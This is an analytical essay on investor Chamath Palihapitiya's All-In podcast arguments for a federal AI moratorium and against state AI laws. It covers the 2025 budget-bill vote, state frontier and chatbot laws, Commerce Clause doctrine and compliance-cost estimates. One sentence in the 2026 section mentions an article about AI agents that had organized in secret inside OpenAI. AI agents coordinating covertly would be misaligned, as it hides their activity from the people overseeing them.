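# Chamath Palihapitiya on State AI Laws and Federal Preemption

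## Who Palihapitiya is, what he said and when

Chamath Palihapitiya is a Silicon Valley investor and one of the four hosts of All-In, a podcast about technology, markets and politics. In 2025 he argued on the show that the US federal government should regulate artificial intelligence under one set of rules, rather than each state writing its own. That year's budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing AI laws, but the Senate removed it. Palihapitiya expressed regret over the removal within days. Three months later he called for "a complete moratorium" while Washington works out a national framework.

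Palihapitiya worked at Facebook under Mark Zuckerberg before leaving for venture capital, and he supports President Trump. Axios (2026) counts him among the most visible and influential technology investors and reports that his opinions carry weight in the White House. One of his podcast co-hosts, David Sacks, worked there as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto in September 2025, according to Nusca (2026) in *David Sacks has concerns about government equity in AI companies*. When Palihapitiya discussed AI law on the podcast, he was therefore sometimes talking to the president's adviser on the subject.

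He also has money in AI. In the May 30, 2025 episode of All-In, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, he said he had just announced a one-gigawatt data center in Arizona. On the show in July, he put the total investment at $25 billion, with two or three billion of equity from his side, and said he could underwrite the deal because the site is downstream of a nuclear reactor. He also has a software company, apparently 8090 (the machine transcript garbles the name), which then employed about thirty people. A data center pays off only if demand for AI keeps growing, so its owner has reason to want light rules, whether state or federal. On his account, small firms like his software company would suffer most under fifty sets of rules. These interests don't make him wrong, but in the same May episode he explained the AI company Anthropic's safety warnings partly by its fundraising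 calendar, so readers can fairly consider his financial interests too.

### State laws, preemption and reconciliation

American states can pass their own laws on most subjects that the Constitution does not reserve to the federal government, which is why consumer protection, insurance and most criminal law differ from state to state. By 2025 Congress had passed no general law on AI, but states had begun passing AI laws.

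Two state laws came up in All-In's episode of October 3, 2025, *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*. Colorado's law, from May 2024, bans what it calls algorithmic discrimination. As Sacks described it, a decision made with AI can break the law if it has a disparate impact on people of a particular age, race or sex, or on people with a disability, even if nobody considered those traits. Both the developer (the company that builds the system) and the deployer (the business that uses it, say to review mortgage applications) can be liable. California's law, SB 53, covers frontier models, the most capable general systems. It requires their developers to publish their approach to safety and report on potential catastrophes such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill that would have required extensive safety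 tests before release.

Counts of these laws varied. In All-In's July 4 episode, *Big Beautiful Bill, Elon/Trump, Dollar Down Big, Harvard’s Money Problems, Figma IPO*, moderator Jason Calacanis cited the National Conference of State Legislatures for more than a thousand AI bills filed in 2025. David Friedberg, the fourth host, believed that about 70 had become law, "if the numbers are right". By October Sacks was saying 118. New laws and different counting methods may each explain part of the gap, but on either figure most bills had not become law. Critics call the result a patchwork of differing state rules. Friedberg used the word "patchwork" in July, while Palihapitiya preferred "50 sets of rules".

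The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can displace state laws. Lawyers call this federal preemption. Congress can replace the states' rules with national ones, which in the AI debate is called a federal framework. It can also temporarily forbid state rules without replacing them, which is called a moratorium. Both are preemption, but the difference matters for judging Palihapitiya's position because he has asked for a moratorium first and national rules afterwards.

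Getting either through the Senate is hard. Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators, because a minority can otherwise block a vote by filibuster. Budget reconciliation, available about once a year, lets a budget bill pass by simple majority. In mid-June, in All-In's *ICE Raids, LA Riots, Strong Economic Data, Politicized Fed, Iran War*, Sacks explained that reconciliation was attractive because the Republicans, with 53 seats, could get something done without any Democrats. However, everything in the bill needs some connection to the budget. The 2025 bill used this procedure and passed the Senate after a 50–50 split, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie.

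House Republicans put the moratorium into that bill in May 2025. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Allen covers the vote and that summer's copyright rulings in *Senate Strikes AI Law Moratorium, Courts Rule on Copyright Cases*.

### The dated record

Palihapitiya made his two main statements after that vote. In the weeks before it, when a statement from him might have helped, he talked about other subjects on the podcast.

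The May 30 episode is the most telling, because the House had already passed the bill and the hosts discussed both AI regulation and the budget at length, but they never connected the two or mentioned the moratorium or state AI laws. Palihapitiya did indicate his general leaning on regulation when he asked whether people should fear government overregulation or "autocomplete", his word for the language models of the day, and answered that autocomplete was not much to be afraid of yet. He asked for only one narrow set of changes to the bill, on energy. He wanted to keep every source of electricity online because he thought economic growth depended on it. Otherwise, he thought Trump should get his way.

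In mid-June, when Calacanis asked him for his thoughts on the bill, Palihapitiya talked about the falling-out between Trump and Elon Musk. The closing segment on AI in All-In's late-June episode, *12 Day War, Socialism Wins in NYC, Stocks All-Time High, AI Copyright*, dealt with copyright and did not cover state laws. Palihapitiya mentioned that a content business he was involved in had licensed its material to OpenAI, and he thought such payments were reasonable.

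Palihapitiya may have had a view before the vote. On July 4 Calacanis recalled that Sacks had talked about AI regulation "the last time" and that he himself had suggested ten years might be too long, so the show had evidently touched on the subject before. Palihapitiya also posts on X, sells a newsletter and has friends in the White House, so he may have expressed a view outside the podcast. But showing that he campaigned for the moratorium would require evidence from outside these conversations.

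The hosts recorded the July 4 episode while the amended bill still had to go back to the House. Calacanis asked whether AI was like abortion, which the states now regulate separately. Palihapitiya rejected the comparison. He said AI was a matter of national security and belonged at the federal level, and he "was disappointed" that the Senate had missed the larger point. He granted that states had legitimate worries about child safety and the rights of Tennessee's musicians, but thought a federal framework could have dealt with them. He called the removal "one of the unfortunate parts of what is otherwise a pretty reasonable bill".

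That is fairly mild. He did not defend the ten-year term or discuss how the provision worked. He also spoke somewhat as if the Senate had rejected a national framework, but the provision would have restricted state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules.

By October 3 he was blunter. Newsom had just signed SB 53, and Sacks had spent several minutes on what he called a regulatory frenzy in the states. Palihapitiya called what was happening "really, really dumb". He warned that fifty sets of rules would leave the industry "impotent" and cited California's separate car emission standards as a precedent. He wanted a complete moratorium, with time for the federal government to work out a single set of rules for the country. He did not say how long the moratorium should last, which state laws it should cover, whether ordinary laws on fraud or child protection would survive it, or what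 should happen if Congress never produced the framework. He left before the conversation ended, so nobody got to ask him about these points.

The listing for the November 7 show on All-In (2025), with the investor Brad Gerstner as guest, includes another discussion of "the need for a federal framework on AI". According to Shortform's *Does OpenAI Need a Bailout?* (2025), a third-party summary, Palihapitiya and Sacks both argued against state rules and for a federal framework, and Palihapitiya brought up the California car standards again. The summary is good enough evidence that he held to his position, but poor evidence of his wording, because it names Zohran Mamdani as the winner of New York's mayoral election in one place and Eric Adams in another.

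The other episodes have a milder version of the same problem. Almost everything Palihapitiya said on this subject was unscripted, and software made the transcripts. It numbers the speakers instead of naming them, and the numbers change between episodes, so Palihapitiya is speaker 4 in July and speaker 2 in October. The speaker is usually clear because the moderator, Calacanis, calls on people by name. Another, cleaner transcript of the July conversation has no speaker labels. In it, one of the hosts concedes that self-driving cars "touch" both the states and the federal government, since they use local roads as well as federal highways. The speaker may well be Palihapitiya, who had just been arguing with Calacanis, but the text alone does not show who it is. If it is Palihapitiya, he allowed the states more room than his general statements suggest.

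A more important garbled word appears in October, when Palihapitiya said that nobody in a state capital would reach as good an answer as the federal government will, "and as Sai will". The transcription software wrote "Sai" for several different words, including Sacks's name in the May 30 episode, and here it most likely means Sacks. If so, Palihapitiya's confidence in the federal government rested partly on his trust in Sacks, a friend who was on the call with him. That is a weaker reason to move a power from fifty legislatures to one, because advisers leave and administrations change.

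### Where his co-hosts stand

An automatic summary attached to the July transcript overstates how much the four hosts agree when it describes a consensus that AI needs federal oversight.

Friedberg comes closest to Palihapitiya's conclusion, but for different reasons. He said on All-In in July that he generally wants states to govern themselves, but that AI services cross state lines as the internet does, and a company like Google or OpenAI could not practically serve customers under dozens of different rules. He called losing preemption his "biggest disappointment" in the negotiation over the bill, which is stronger than anything Palihapitiya said that day. But Friedberg does not share the view of national rivalry that Palihapitiya relies on. On May 30 he called the AI race between nations "a false narrative" and asked who had won the industrial revolution.

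In October Friedberg wanted Congress to pass a law setting standards for AI and stating what the states can and cannot do. He objected that the state bills give officials the power to inspect and approve systems instead of punishing people for harm. A proper law, he said, would read more like "if your AI kills someone, you are going to jail". He thought that existing civil and criminal law already covered much of the harm people worry about. His objection to inspection powers would apply equally to a federal agency, so he and Palihapitiya, who left the content of the framework to Washington, could disagree once Congress began drafting.

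Sacks missed the July 4 episode. In October he gave the most detailed case against the state laws, and parts of it were more measured than his talk of a frenzy suggests. He told All-In that California's reporting requirements alone would be red tape but "wouldn't be so bad". He objected to having fifty such regimes, each with its own deadlines and its own office to report to, which he called a trap for startups. He also feared that more state laws would follow, and said that Scott Wiener, the legislator behind SB 53, belonged to a bloc with 17 further AI bills. He also made an openly political argument. He expected Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination to push developers to adjust their models' answers to suit diversity policies, and he warned Republicans that without a federal standard the Democratic states would bring back "woke AI". Palihapitiya said only that some states would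 write conservative laws and others progressive ones.

Friedberg then asked Sacks about the prospects in Congress. Sacks replied that the moratorium had been well intentioned but had lacked support in both parties, and that many Republicans were too angry with the big technology companies to vote for anything that looked like help for them. Sacks now wanted a single federal standard, which Trump had backed in a speech on July 23. He did not address Palihapitiya's call for another moratorium in that answer.

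Calacanis is the only host who never took a side. In July he argued the states' side, saying that AI will affect different places differently and that a national framework could grow out of what states learn, but he added that this was not necessarily his own position. He also thought cities should probably have a say over self-driving cars on their streets. In October he listed things Americans already let states decide, including taxes, alcohol, education and transportation, and asked for the best case for treating AI the same way. Friedberg said he entirely favored a federated republic, then returned to the bills' faults. At the end Calacanis said he was "torn". He had moved to Texas for freedoms that other states do not offer and liked the idea of states having their own rights, but he disliked how these laws were written.

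## Why he says AI must be regulated nationally

On the All-In podcast in July 2025, Palihapitiya called AI "the tip of the spear" of American technological supremacy, which he said is how the country gets economic supremacy. He argued that some things are so fundamental to American supremacy, safety and security that the federal government has to regulate them, and he put AI at the top of that list. He concluded that it makes as much sense for states to pass AI laws as to have "competitive armies".

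Friedberg, who calls the AI race between nations a false narrative, would dispute the start of this argument. But someone could accept every premise and still not reach the conclusion, because states partly control many things that matter to national power, including electricity. Later in the same conversation, Palihapitiya said the big risk was achieving great things in technology and robotics without the electricity to run them. He also said that state and local regulators, more than federal ones, would decide how soon new nuclear plants could start. He complained about this but didn't propose taking the regulation of power plants away from the states, as he should have if importance to security determines which government should regulate.

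Armies are also a special case because the Constitution bars states from keeping troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress, and it has no such clause for technology. A state army could fight the national one, but a state rule on how landlords use AI to screen tenants doesn't compete with anything the Pentagon does. Sacks weakened the comparison further on All-In in October, a few minutes before Palihapitiya called for a moratorium. He said people had been wrong to liken AI to nuclear weapons, because it is mostly a consumer and business product and the vast majority of its uses are benign.

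### Abortion and the FDA

Palihapitiya rejected the comparison between AI and abortion because he didn't think AI was about individual rights in the same way. He told All-In that abortion is a matter between a woman and "her doctor, her partner, her God". He thought no single rule suits everyone, so it was reasonable for states to set their own and for a woman to choose which state to go to.

This is an odd reason for leaving abortion to the states, because if the decision belongs to a woman and her doctor, a state legislature has no better claim to it than Congress does. Calacanis had a different objection, that AI will also affect people individually, for example as owners of creative work.

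The reply is almost certainly Palihapitiya's, though the transcript doesn't name the speaker. He said that taking drugs is also a question of individual sovereignty, yet no state can get around the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Calacanis pointed out that cannabis is an exception in practice, since the federal government has largely not enforced its ban.

The FDA example weakens the abortion one. If the federal government can properly regulate something as individual as what people swallow, then calling a matter individual doesn't show which government should regulate it. The FDA is still a better comparison than the army, because medicines, like AI models, are products that companies sell nationally and people use locally. But states share in regulating medicines. The FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug, while the states license the doctors who prescribe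 it and the pharmacists who dispense it. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court also let a patient sue a manufacturer under state law over the warnings on an FDA-approved drug.

The federal part of that arrangement is also strict. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favors tighter rules for the industry, describes it as a system of approval before sale that makes companies responsible for vetting their products. States can't bypass the FDA because Congress created a federal approval system, but as of July 2025 it had created nothing comparable for AI.

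### Building models and using them

The army comparison fits best where a state tells a company how to build or test a frontier model. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon threatens the whole country, and federal agencies have the classified intelligence to judge the threat. Even some opponents of preemption accept a federal role here. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, wants states to stay free to regulate, but in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* he also asks Congress to set minimum rules on existential safety, national security and harms that cross borders.

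Many state AI laws regulate how businesses use AI models, such as when an employer ranks applicants, an insurer sets a premium, or a clinic decides who gets treatment. States regulated all of these activities long before AI, and since 1945 federal law has expressly left most insurance regulation to them. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) give the example of a New York bill that would create liability for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. New York issues those licenses, so it is hard to see why it should need federal permission to protect them.

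Palihapitiya conceded that states had valid worries about child safety and musicians. Both worries are about how AI is used, but he wanted Washington to handle those too. Some in Congress have since proposed a narrower restriction on states than he wanted. The Great American AI Act, a bill that Weinberg criticizes, would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

A state rule about how AI is used can also affect how it is built. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, for example, covers developers as well as the lenders who use their models. Sacks said on All-In that discrimination was already illegal, so what the law added was to get "into the tool itself". A developer worried about the Colorado law might change its model, and lenders would then use the changed model on borrowers in Ohio too. This is a good argument against holding developers responsible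 for every decision their customers make, but a much weaker one against Colorado regulating lenders in Colorado.

### The Commerce Clause

Sacks added a constitutional argument that Palihapitiya had not made. The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states, and Sacks said on All-In that it exists to create "a seamless national market economy". In the 1990s, he said, an American internet startup that won its home market was close to winning the world market, while a Dutch or British one still had to work out the rules of some thirty other European countries. He thought fifty sets of product rules would eliminate that advantage.

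This argument is economically plausible, and it explains why Congress can displace state AI laws. It doesn't mean that states have to wait for Congress to act. Until it does, courts apply a narrower doctrine, the dormant Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can interfere with trade across their borders. Perault and Ramaswamy explain the doctrine in detail, but they wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, so they have an interest in the doctrine being strong.

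A state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders. It also may not burden interstate trade in a way that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefit, a test from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*. Some courts add that a state can't control business wholly outside its borders. A federal appeals court used that principle in 2025 to strike down a Minnesota law on insulin prices.

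The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* showed how much a state can legally affect businesses outside its borders. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, which affected farmers as far away as Indiana and North Carolina. The four dissenting justices pointed to a price increase of 9.2 percent, but the majority upheld the law. It reasoned that farmers could follow California's rule everywhere, set aside part of their production for California, or stop selling there.

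Perault and Ramaswamy think a small AI developer has fewer choices than a pig farmer. New York's RAISE Act, which was awaiting the governor's decision when they wrote, covers models deployed in the state. A company in Seattle might therefore be liable if someone else builds a New York service on its model. If the company lets anyone download the model, it can hardly keep the model out of New York. Six of the nine justices in the pork case wanted to keep the *Pike* test, so a court might accept this argument against some state laws.

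But it would have to do so law by law, weighing costs against benefits, and most laws on local uses would probably survive. Perault and Ramaswamy want Congress to govern the national AI market and states to police fraud, discrimination and other harmful uses within their borders. This would give states much more power than the army comparison implies, and the proposal comes from investors on Palihapitiya's side of the argument.

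### Whether Washington would do better

In October, Palihapitiya said on All-In that no state capital would match the federal answer because people there lack the "intellectual wherewithal". He credited the point to Friedberg, who had just said that legislators don't understand how companies build and deploy these models.

Friedberg had given an example on All-In in July. He said that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, decided which models needed review by counting their parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. He called this naive because robots and self-driving cars will run on quite different kinds of models. Size is a crude measure of danger, but SB 1047 used the computing power and cost of training instead. President Biden's 2023 executive order had already used the same computing threshold, 10^26 operations, so any criticism of that threshold also applies to federal policy.

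A bigger problem is that Palihapitiya compared state laws with a federal framework that did not exist. Perault and Ramaswamy count more than 100 AI laws enacted by the states in 2024 and none by Congress. Weinberg adds that Congress has not passed a general privacy law since the internet began, and that its technology laws are narrow and reactive. The federal government may well have better experts, but that only helps if Congress passes something. Palihapitiya was asking for a framework, so he can't defend Congress's record by arguing that it was right to leave the internet mostly alone, even though the industry Sacks admires did grow up under that policy.

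State laws can be useful even if the states are no cleverer than Congress. Weinberg writes that "Parallel beats serial", meaning that independent legislatures come up with independent ideas and cover ground that a single regulator would miss. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, use the old description of the states as "laboratories of democracy". They think states can act faster and are closer to the people affected, and that comparing the results could improve federal policy later. Sacks complained in October that nobody agreed on what AI regulation was supposed to do, so the states were making things up. If nobody knows the right rule yet, that is also a reason to try several before imposing one on everybody.

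The argument for states as laboratories is weakened because one state's rules can spread to the others. Sacks told All-In that California is such a large market that its vehicle emission standards ended up applying to every other state. A company that offers one AI model nationwide may likewise build it to suit the strictest large state. Texans would then live under rules written by Californian legislators whom they can't vote out, and there would be no unaffected states left to compare with California. I find no good answer to this for rules that dictate how a frontier model behaves. It matters less for SB 53, whose effect on other states is mainly a published safety plan, and less still for a state's rules on its own insurers.

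### What he wanted in 2023

Two years earlier, Palihapitiya had wanted much more from the federal government. In an opinion article for The Information, a technology news site, he complained that people in his industry balk at any mention of regulation. He wrote that history shows expert oversight helps an economy to scale, even when governments start late or do it badly at first. He called regulation "a necessary and proven boundary condition of capitalism". The article's subtitle presents federal oversight as a way to keep people safe and scale the technology sustainably. His own site dates the article May 9, 2023.

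On the podcast that spring, he proposed a new agency modeled on the FDA. It would have its own experts and would test AI systems in a sealed-off copy of the internet before anyone could release them widely. He worried that autonomous agents could exploit security flaws, and he thought the danger justified slowing down some small developers. Sacks replied that approvals would go to the politically connected, and Friedberg said that development would move abroad.

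By then, he had also heard the objection about Congress. Roddy Lindsay, a startup founder, argued in the same opinion section of The Information that AI advances in days and weeks while government regulation takes years or decades. Palihapitiya and Lindsay then appeared on The Information's panel *How We Can Regulate AI Even if Congress Won't Act*.

Palihapitiya already favored federal regulation in 2023, when he wanted an agency that could keep a dangerous AI system off the market, so he didn't invent the position to defeat state laws. But the role he wanted the federal government to play later changed. In July 2025 he mentioned the FDA only to show that states can't overrule it, and by October he wanted to stop states from regulating AI before the federal rules were settled.

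### Open models and China in 2026

By the summer of 2026 he was warning against federal restrictions on open AI models, which others can download and run themselves. Some people in the United States had called for such restrictions after Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a blind test of front-end programming. Palihapitiya's response on the podcast that July comes from a Chinese-language report, 卜's *硅谷知名风投家警告：若封禁开源AI，成本压力或致整个美股崩盘*, so his exact English wording is missing.

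He predicted that the American stock market would crash if the government forced companies to use closed commercial models. A company like Coca-Cola would pay 50 to 100 times as much for AI as it would for the best alternative, while its foreign competitors would not. Investors would then mark down its shares. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI would eventually suffer too, because their revenue would depend on regulation in one country instead of on customers choosing them. The price difference and the crash are his own forecasts, but the mechanism is reasonable because a ban on cheap suppliers raises costs for the firms that have to obey it.

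He continued this theme on August 30 in a post about an article on AI agents that had organized in secret inside OpenAI. In the post, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns an OpenAI safety story will be used to shut* (2026) reproduces, he called the article "extremely meticulous" and predicted that people would use it to "shut down open source". Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Palihapitiya read this as a case for concentrating power with Anthropic, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026). In 2023, he had himself wanted a regulator because of runaway agents.

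None of this contradicts his July 2025 argument outright, because that argument was about which government should decide, while his 2026 statements were about what it should decide. He was already fairly relaxed about open models in October 2025, when he said on All-In that he was reassured because security firms and rival labs were testing them hard for weaknesses. He can also argue that cheap AI strengthens American companies, which is how he thinks the country gains economic supremacy.

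His claim that the federal government is more competent is harder to defend. In 2025 he was sure it would find a better answer than any state. A year later he feared it might adopt a ruinous one that benefited a few labs. Sanders and Schneier had accused AI companies of using the race with China to escape regulation and win subsidies, and Palihapitiya now suspected the labs of using safety fears to get rules that suited them. If lobbyists can influence federal policy that much, a single national rule lets them focus on one government, and states can't adopt a different rule if the national one is a mistake.

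## What he says fifty sets of rules would cost

In July 2025 Palihapitiya said on All-In that if every state wrote its own AI rules, the fifty regimes would slow down startups and smaller companies, which lack the "economic heft" to fight the rules, work with them or figure them out. He said this would "advantage a handful of incumbents". He thought this was a particular problem because the industry is still developing and its incumbents aren't yet mature.

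In October he went much further, saying on All-In that fifty sets of rules would leave AI unable to generate "any positive economic output". That prediction covers the whole industry, including Google and OpenAI, and is hard to reconcile with the July one, since rules that ruined every company would give the largest ones little advantage. The July prediction is much more plausible, and someone can accept it while rejecting the October one.

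### Why small firms would pay more

Much of the work of complying with a law costs about the same for a company of any size. Every company has to read the law, document its system and file reports. A company that has done this for one state can reuse part of the work in the next.

A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that complying with one state's regime costs F a year, and that a share s of the work carries over to each further state. The first state costs F and every other state costs F(1 − s), so N states cost:

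F[1 + (N − 1)(1 − s)]

Suppose complying with one set of rules costs $50,000 and there are 50 sets. If no work carries over from one set to another, the total is $2.5 million. If nine-tenths of the work carries over to each set after the first, the total is $295,000. A startup with $2 million in revenue would spend 125 percent of its revenue in the first case and about 15 percent in the second, still a heavy expense. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend at most 0.025 percent.

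Exemptions for small firms change the result again. Suppose 45 of the 50 states exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The startup then has to follow only five sets of rules, which would cost it $250,000 if none of the work done for one state carries over to the others, and $70,000 if nine-tenths of it does. The large company would still pay to comply with all fifty. If every state exempted the startup, it would pay nothing, and state regulation would slightly favor startups over incumbents.

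The formula assumes that a company can obey all the laws at once. If one state required what another prohibited, the company would have to sell different products or leave a state. O'Donoghue (2025), in *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse*, knew of no such conflict between state AI laws that June. Her example of the ordinary problem was Colorado and Utah, which require different disclosures, so a company needs a separate process for each. She opposed the moratorium but accepted that startups bear relatively more of this cost.

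### How many laws there are

The hosts' figure of more than a thousand state bills in 2025 greatly overstates how many would affect AI developers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went through the bills for *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*. He found that roughly 40 percent weren't really about AI, and that about 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirements on AI developers. That would leave around 60 out of a thousand. Roughly 80 percent of state bills never become law. Adler would be surprised if more than 40 or so proposals a year mattered for frontier AI.

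Counts of enacted state AI laws range from 6 to 219. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, used a Vanderbilt University database of 1,065 bills active in 2025, of which governors had signed 219 by August. They also cite an International Association of Privacy Professionals tracker that listed 56 bills, only 6 of which passed. Friedberg's 70 and Sacks's 118 fall between these counts, as does the figure of at least 145 in a Fortune opinion piece, *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026).

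The counts differ mainly because they include different kinds of laws. The Vanderbilt database includes laws that merely set up a task force or allocate money. The narrow tracker includes only laws that regulate private companies and apply across industries, so it would leave out a law on AI in health insurance. For a startup selling software to health insurers, 6 is therefore too low a count of the laws that apply to its product, and 219 is far too high.

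Winters and Weiland work for the Consumer Federation of America, which wants states to keep regulating. Their count also challenges a claim from opponents of state regulation, since 136 of the 219 signed laws came from states that Trump won in 2024. Sacks had said that Republican states regulate more lightly, but a count of laws can't show whether he was right.

### Who has to obey them

California's SB 53 covers companies that train frontier models, which the law defines by the computing power used in training. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch". A startup that builds an app on someone else's model has nothing to file under the law. The same is almost certainly true of Palihapitiya's software company, which has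 about thirty employees.

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, was much closer to what he feared. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care, and it also required yearly impact assessments. Deployers with fewer than fifty employees could avoid some of the heaviest duties, but a small company that sold hiring software could not. If other states had copied this law with their own definitions and forms, his July prediction would have looked strong.

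The law never took effect. Colorado first delayed it from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says the new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, and that violations can bring penalties of up to $20,000 each.

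The remaining requirements are mostly paperwork and customer service. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it fails. A deployer must tell people when it uses such a system for decisions about matters like jobs, loans or housing. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can ask for a human review.

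The new law can still apply to small firms. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a developer or deployer as a person doing business in Colorado, with no minimum size. The law does reduce duplication in places. A lender that already sends the notices federal credit law requires can use the same notice for Colorado if it covers what Colorado requires, so nearly all of the work on that notice carries over.

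### Whether the frontier laws conflict

After the moratorium failed, Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in *The State of State AI Law* (2025) that the states' frontier bills could either converge or become the patchwork the moratorium's supporters had feared. At the time, New York's bill, unlike California's, used a test based on how much a company had spent on training. New York has since adopted California's revenue threshold and measure of computing power. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues compare all three laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

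| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | Same, and more than $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophe | More than 50 | 100-person threshold | More than 50 |
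| Time to report a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

A developer can satisfy all three states on these points if it reports every incident within 72 hours, uses the threshold of 50 people and pays for the Illinois audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. Levi and colleagues call the result an emerging patchwork, which is fair in that developers have three agencies to deal with. But for frontier models, s is high and N was three in 2026.

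The three states also planned for a federal law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a state agency can let developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's own if the federal one is at least as strict. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting, while Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and audits. This reduces duplicate work, but state officials still decide which federal standards qualify.

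Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law, and takes this as a sign that they don't expect it to be onerous. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* asks readers to consider why Anthropic wants regulation, hinting that incumbents like rules that keep competitors out. But the audit and the published safety framework are required only above $500 million in revenue, so it is hard to see how they would keep out a company with $2 million.

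### Where the rules do differ

Laws on companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support, are better evidence for Palihapitiya's argument. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve as of September 2026. New York's, California's and Hawaii's were already in effect, and the other nine start in 2027. Most of the laws deal with the same few things, such as telling users they are talking to an AI, protecting minors and responding to users in crisis. But they differ significantly in which products they cover and what they require.

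In the hypothetical example, complying with twelve laws would cost the startup $325,000 a year if half the work carried over between them. That is more than it would pay to comply with fifty laws if nine-tenths of the work carried over. A small company can therefore be worse off with a moderate number of laws that partly disagree than with near-identical laws in every state. The phrase "fifty sets of rules" emphasizes the number of laws, but how much they overlap matters at least as much.

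Some laws also do more than add paperwork. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, says in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) that a Tennessee law, SB 1493, makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to do things such as provide emotional support or simulate human conversation, and lets people sue for $150,000. Engine has an interest in the harshest reading of the law, but if that reading is right, a small chatbot company can't solve the problem by hiring a compliance officer, and Palihapitiya's worry about startups is entirely reasonable in that market.

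### What compliance costs in practice

There is little good data on what state AI laws cost companies. The most alarming figure comes from the Fortune opinion piece, which says that PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle startup, budgeted $10,000 for complying with America's AI regulations, but the cost exceeded $344,000 per project. The company later went out of business.

The figure comes from *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023), and it isn't about American state AI laws. The paper came out more than a year before Colorado passed its first AI law. Wu and Liu were PerceptIn's chief operating officer and chief executive. Their three examples are a test site in China that cost $300,000 a year, a pilot in a European city, and a $500,000 campaign to win the confidence of the Japanese government. The $10,000 budget was for the European pilot, which ended up costing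 $200,000. The $344,000 was the company's average across projects.

The same Fortune piece credits Harvard Kennedy School researchers with finding that a 200 percent rise in fixed compliance costs turns a startup's 13 percent profit margin into a 7 percent loss. This result comes from a simulation in Wu and Liu's paper, which compares a startup with $2 million in revenue to a larger firm with $20 million. Both pay an extra $400,000, and the larger firm's margin falls only from 22 to 20 percent. The simulation is a good illustration of why fixed costs hurt small firms, but Wu and Liu chose the numbers, so it can't show how large the costs are.

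The business lobby has more relevant evidence. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, report that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. They estimate that California's rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year. If F were $16,000 and nine-tenths of the work carried over to each additional state, complying in all fifty would cost about $94,000 a year. That would be a real burden for a firm with $2 million in revenue, though much of the $16,000 has little to do with AI.

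Crenshaw and Richards also give much larger estimates, up to 713,000 lost jobs and $53.7 billion in lost output by 2030, based on applying the expected effects of Colorado's 2024 law to the whole country. This measures the cost of one strict law everywhere rather than the cost of a patchwork. A federal framework with the same content would presumably cost about as much. Colorado has also repealed the law before anyone could observe its effects.

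### The comparison with California's car rules

Palihapitiya cited California's separate emission rules for cars to support his October prediction. He said that going from one set of rules to two had pushed most carmakers toward break-even or massive losses, and then asked listeners to imagine fifty sets.

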